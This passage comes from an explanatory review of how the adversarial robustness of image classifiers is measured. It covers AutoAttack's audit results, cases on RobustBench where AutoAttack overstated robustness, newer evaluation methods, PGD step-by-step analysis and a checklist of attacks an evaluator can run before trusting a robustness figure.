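| Pang and colleagues' ResNet-110 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
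| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The audit changed the ranking of the defenses as well as their measured accuracy. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, bilateral training and k-winners-take-all had all reported higher accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, but all four scored below it in the audit. Against the first three, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy higher than the original papers had reported, so a better step size did not help until the loss changed too.

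Each of the four attacks in the ensemble fell well short of the best single attack on at least one model. The largest gap was about 89 points for both Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR. FAB didn't break a single image on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack did best. Running all four also helped when different attacks broke different images. On the model defended with bilateral training, the ensemble left accuracy 2.2 points lower than its best member did.

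Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. AutoAttack gave lower accuracies than reported in all nine, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. In three of the tests, they averaged 20 gradients at each step. The other six were on versions of one defence, which they attacked without averaging because its randomness had little influence.

AutoAttack can also be compared with DAA if the two networks by Mądry and colleagues are the secret ones from MadryLab's contests, which seems likely because the reported accuracies match the leaderboards. If so, AutoAttack broke 67 more CIFAR-10 images than DAA's entry (44.04% accuracy under attack, against 44.71%) and came within four images of the best result there. On MNIST, AutoAttack's 88.50% was slightly better than the 88.56% of DAA's merged entry, but later variants of DAA reached 88.32% and 88.06%. The contest entrants could tune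 their attacks to one network without limit, whereas AutoAttack used the same settings for every network.

### Where AutoAttack was too optimistic

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for a public ranking of robust image classifiers. They exclude models that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack works reliably on such models. For each model, the ranking also lists the lowest accuracy found with any other attack. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

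In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench for a budget of 8/255 had 99 entries. A WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images led with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. For 16 entries, another evaluation had given a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. In 11 of these cases, it was AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, which lowered the result by at most 0.13 percentage points. But AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by more than two points on four other entries.

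The largest of these errors was on k-winners-take-all, where a run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. In the other three cases, researchers had added a component to a network that was already robust:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
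| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

(The ranking names the original network for the neural ODE only by a code, which appears to match the entry with 66.56%.)

Each component seemed to make its network more robust under AutoAttack, but under the best attack, each network did worse with the component than without it. These attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, the attacker replaced the component's gradient with an approximation and ran Auto-PGD. For the neural ODE, adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled the modified one. AutoAttack alone would have put the first MeanSparse network at the top of the ranking.

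The last column removes the evidence that the components helped, but it doesn't prove that they did harm, because the original networks may not have faced equally specific attacks. The other 83 entries have no lower figure from another attack, but nobody may have tried one on some of them.

Croce and colleagues also warn against testing new attacks on only one or two well-known networks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the two best attacks differed by 0.03 points, and some attacks may have become specialised to it. The same concern applies to the original evidence for DAA, most of which came from MadryLab's networks.

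### Newer tests

In 2021 a competition held with a computer-vision workshop compared white-box attacks on a range of defended models. AttackBench, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), ranks attacks by how close their perturbations are in size to the smallest found by any of the tested attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) aims to speed up evaluation with a quick screening step before the slower attacks. The screening score measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes and takes about a thirtieth of the time. Talluri reports that it ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. At 0.81, the two methods would put about 90% of pairs of networks in the same order. Neighbours on RobustBench often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the score can't determine their order. It also produces no adversarial examples, so it gives no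 upper bound on robust accuracy.

Some newer attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. Talluri cites one, Margin Decomposition, that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. The same review describes two results from 2025 that revealed errors in earlier evaluations. The apparent robustness of diffusion purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before classification, collapsed when the attacker computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Talluri's summaries need checking against the originals, because Talluri writes that AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points "in most cases", when it did so for 13 of 49 deterministic models.

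### What PGD's path reveals

An evaluator can record every step of PGD instead of only the final image. Durgule did this on Fashion-MNIST with three copies of a small convolutional network: one trained without attacks, one trained against PGD at ε = 0.1 and one trained against PGD at ε = 0.2. For each, Durgule followed a single 20-step run at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

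The mean loss rose quickly on the undefended network and slowly on the other two, where it ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reveal how robust a network is, because these two networks have very different robust accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%. But those accuracies are for ε = 0.2, while the losses are for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies were also similar, 72.98% and 75.26%. The study therefore gives only weak evidence against loss curves as a measure of robustness.

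The agreement between successive gradients was also a poor guide, because the more robust network had less consistent gradients. At the first step, the mean cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2.

The step at which each image first fooled the network separated the three networks most clearly. Most failures on the undefended network came at the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure is close to robust accuracy, since an image that survives every step counts as robust under that run. If images are still failing in the last few steps, the run was probably too short and more steps would make others fail. If failures stopped early, the attack may have converged, or it may have got stuck on a zero gradient. These results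 come from one dataset and one small architecture, so it is unknown how reliable these signs are elsewhere, and none of the three networks was known to mask its gradients.

### Checks before trusting a figure

The easiest checks concern PGD itself. An evaluator should increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then try several step sizes at that length, and only then add restarts, because restarting a run that is too short mostly repeats the same failure. If accuracy doesn't change with step size, the evaluator should next count the gradient components that are exactly zero.

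Evaluators should then repeat each run with both cross-entropy and a loss based on the scores, such as CW or DLR. A large difference in the results suggests that one loss is failing on this network.

The next step is a gradient-free attack with enough queries to have a real chance of succeeding. Square Attack reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries, and to 8.0% on a subset of 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. If Square Attack fails, that is weak evidence of robustness. On one of Pang and colleagues' ensembles, at a perturbation budget of 0.02, it left accuracy at 88.55%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced it to 0.18%.

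The most demanding check is an attack designed for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences in their audit this way, although nearly all the original papers had included some attack adapted to the defence. Their main advice is to keep the attack simple and to check that a higher loss means a more successful attack. One defence, for example, used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its developers tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the network predicts. Attacking one wrong class and its detector at a time lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

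Defences that reject suspicious inputs need their own attacks because AutoAttack can't test them directly. One such defence adds noise to an image and checks whether the model's scores change more than they would for an unaltered image. Standard attacks produce images that are either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the input until its scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17% with perturbations of up to 8/255, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.

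Removing the perturbation budget is a useful test of an attack's code. With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole input, so the attack should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in the evaluation of a speech-recognition defence because the evaluation's attack sometimes failed even without a limit. After they corrected the attack's objective, it succeeded every time with small changes to the audio.

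No fixed set of attacks can replace adapting attacks to each defence, since a developer can always build a fragile model that happens to stop the fixed set. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences in the audit, and it only partly succeeded against two that the adapted attacks broke completely.
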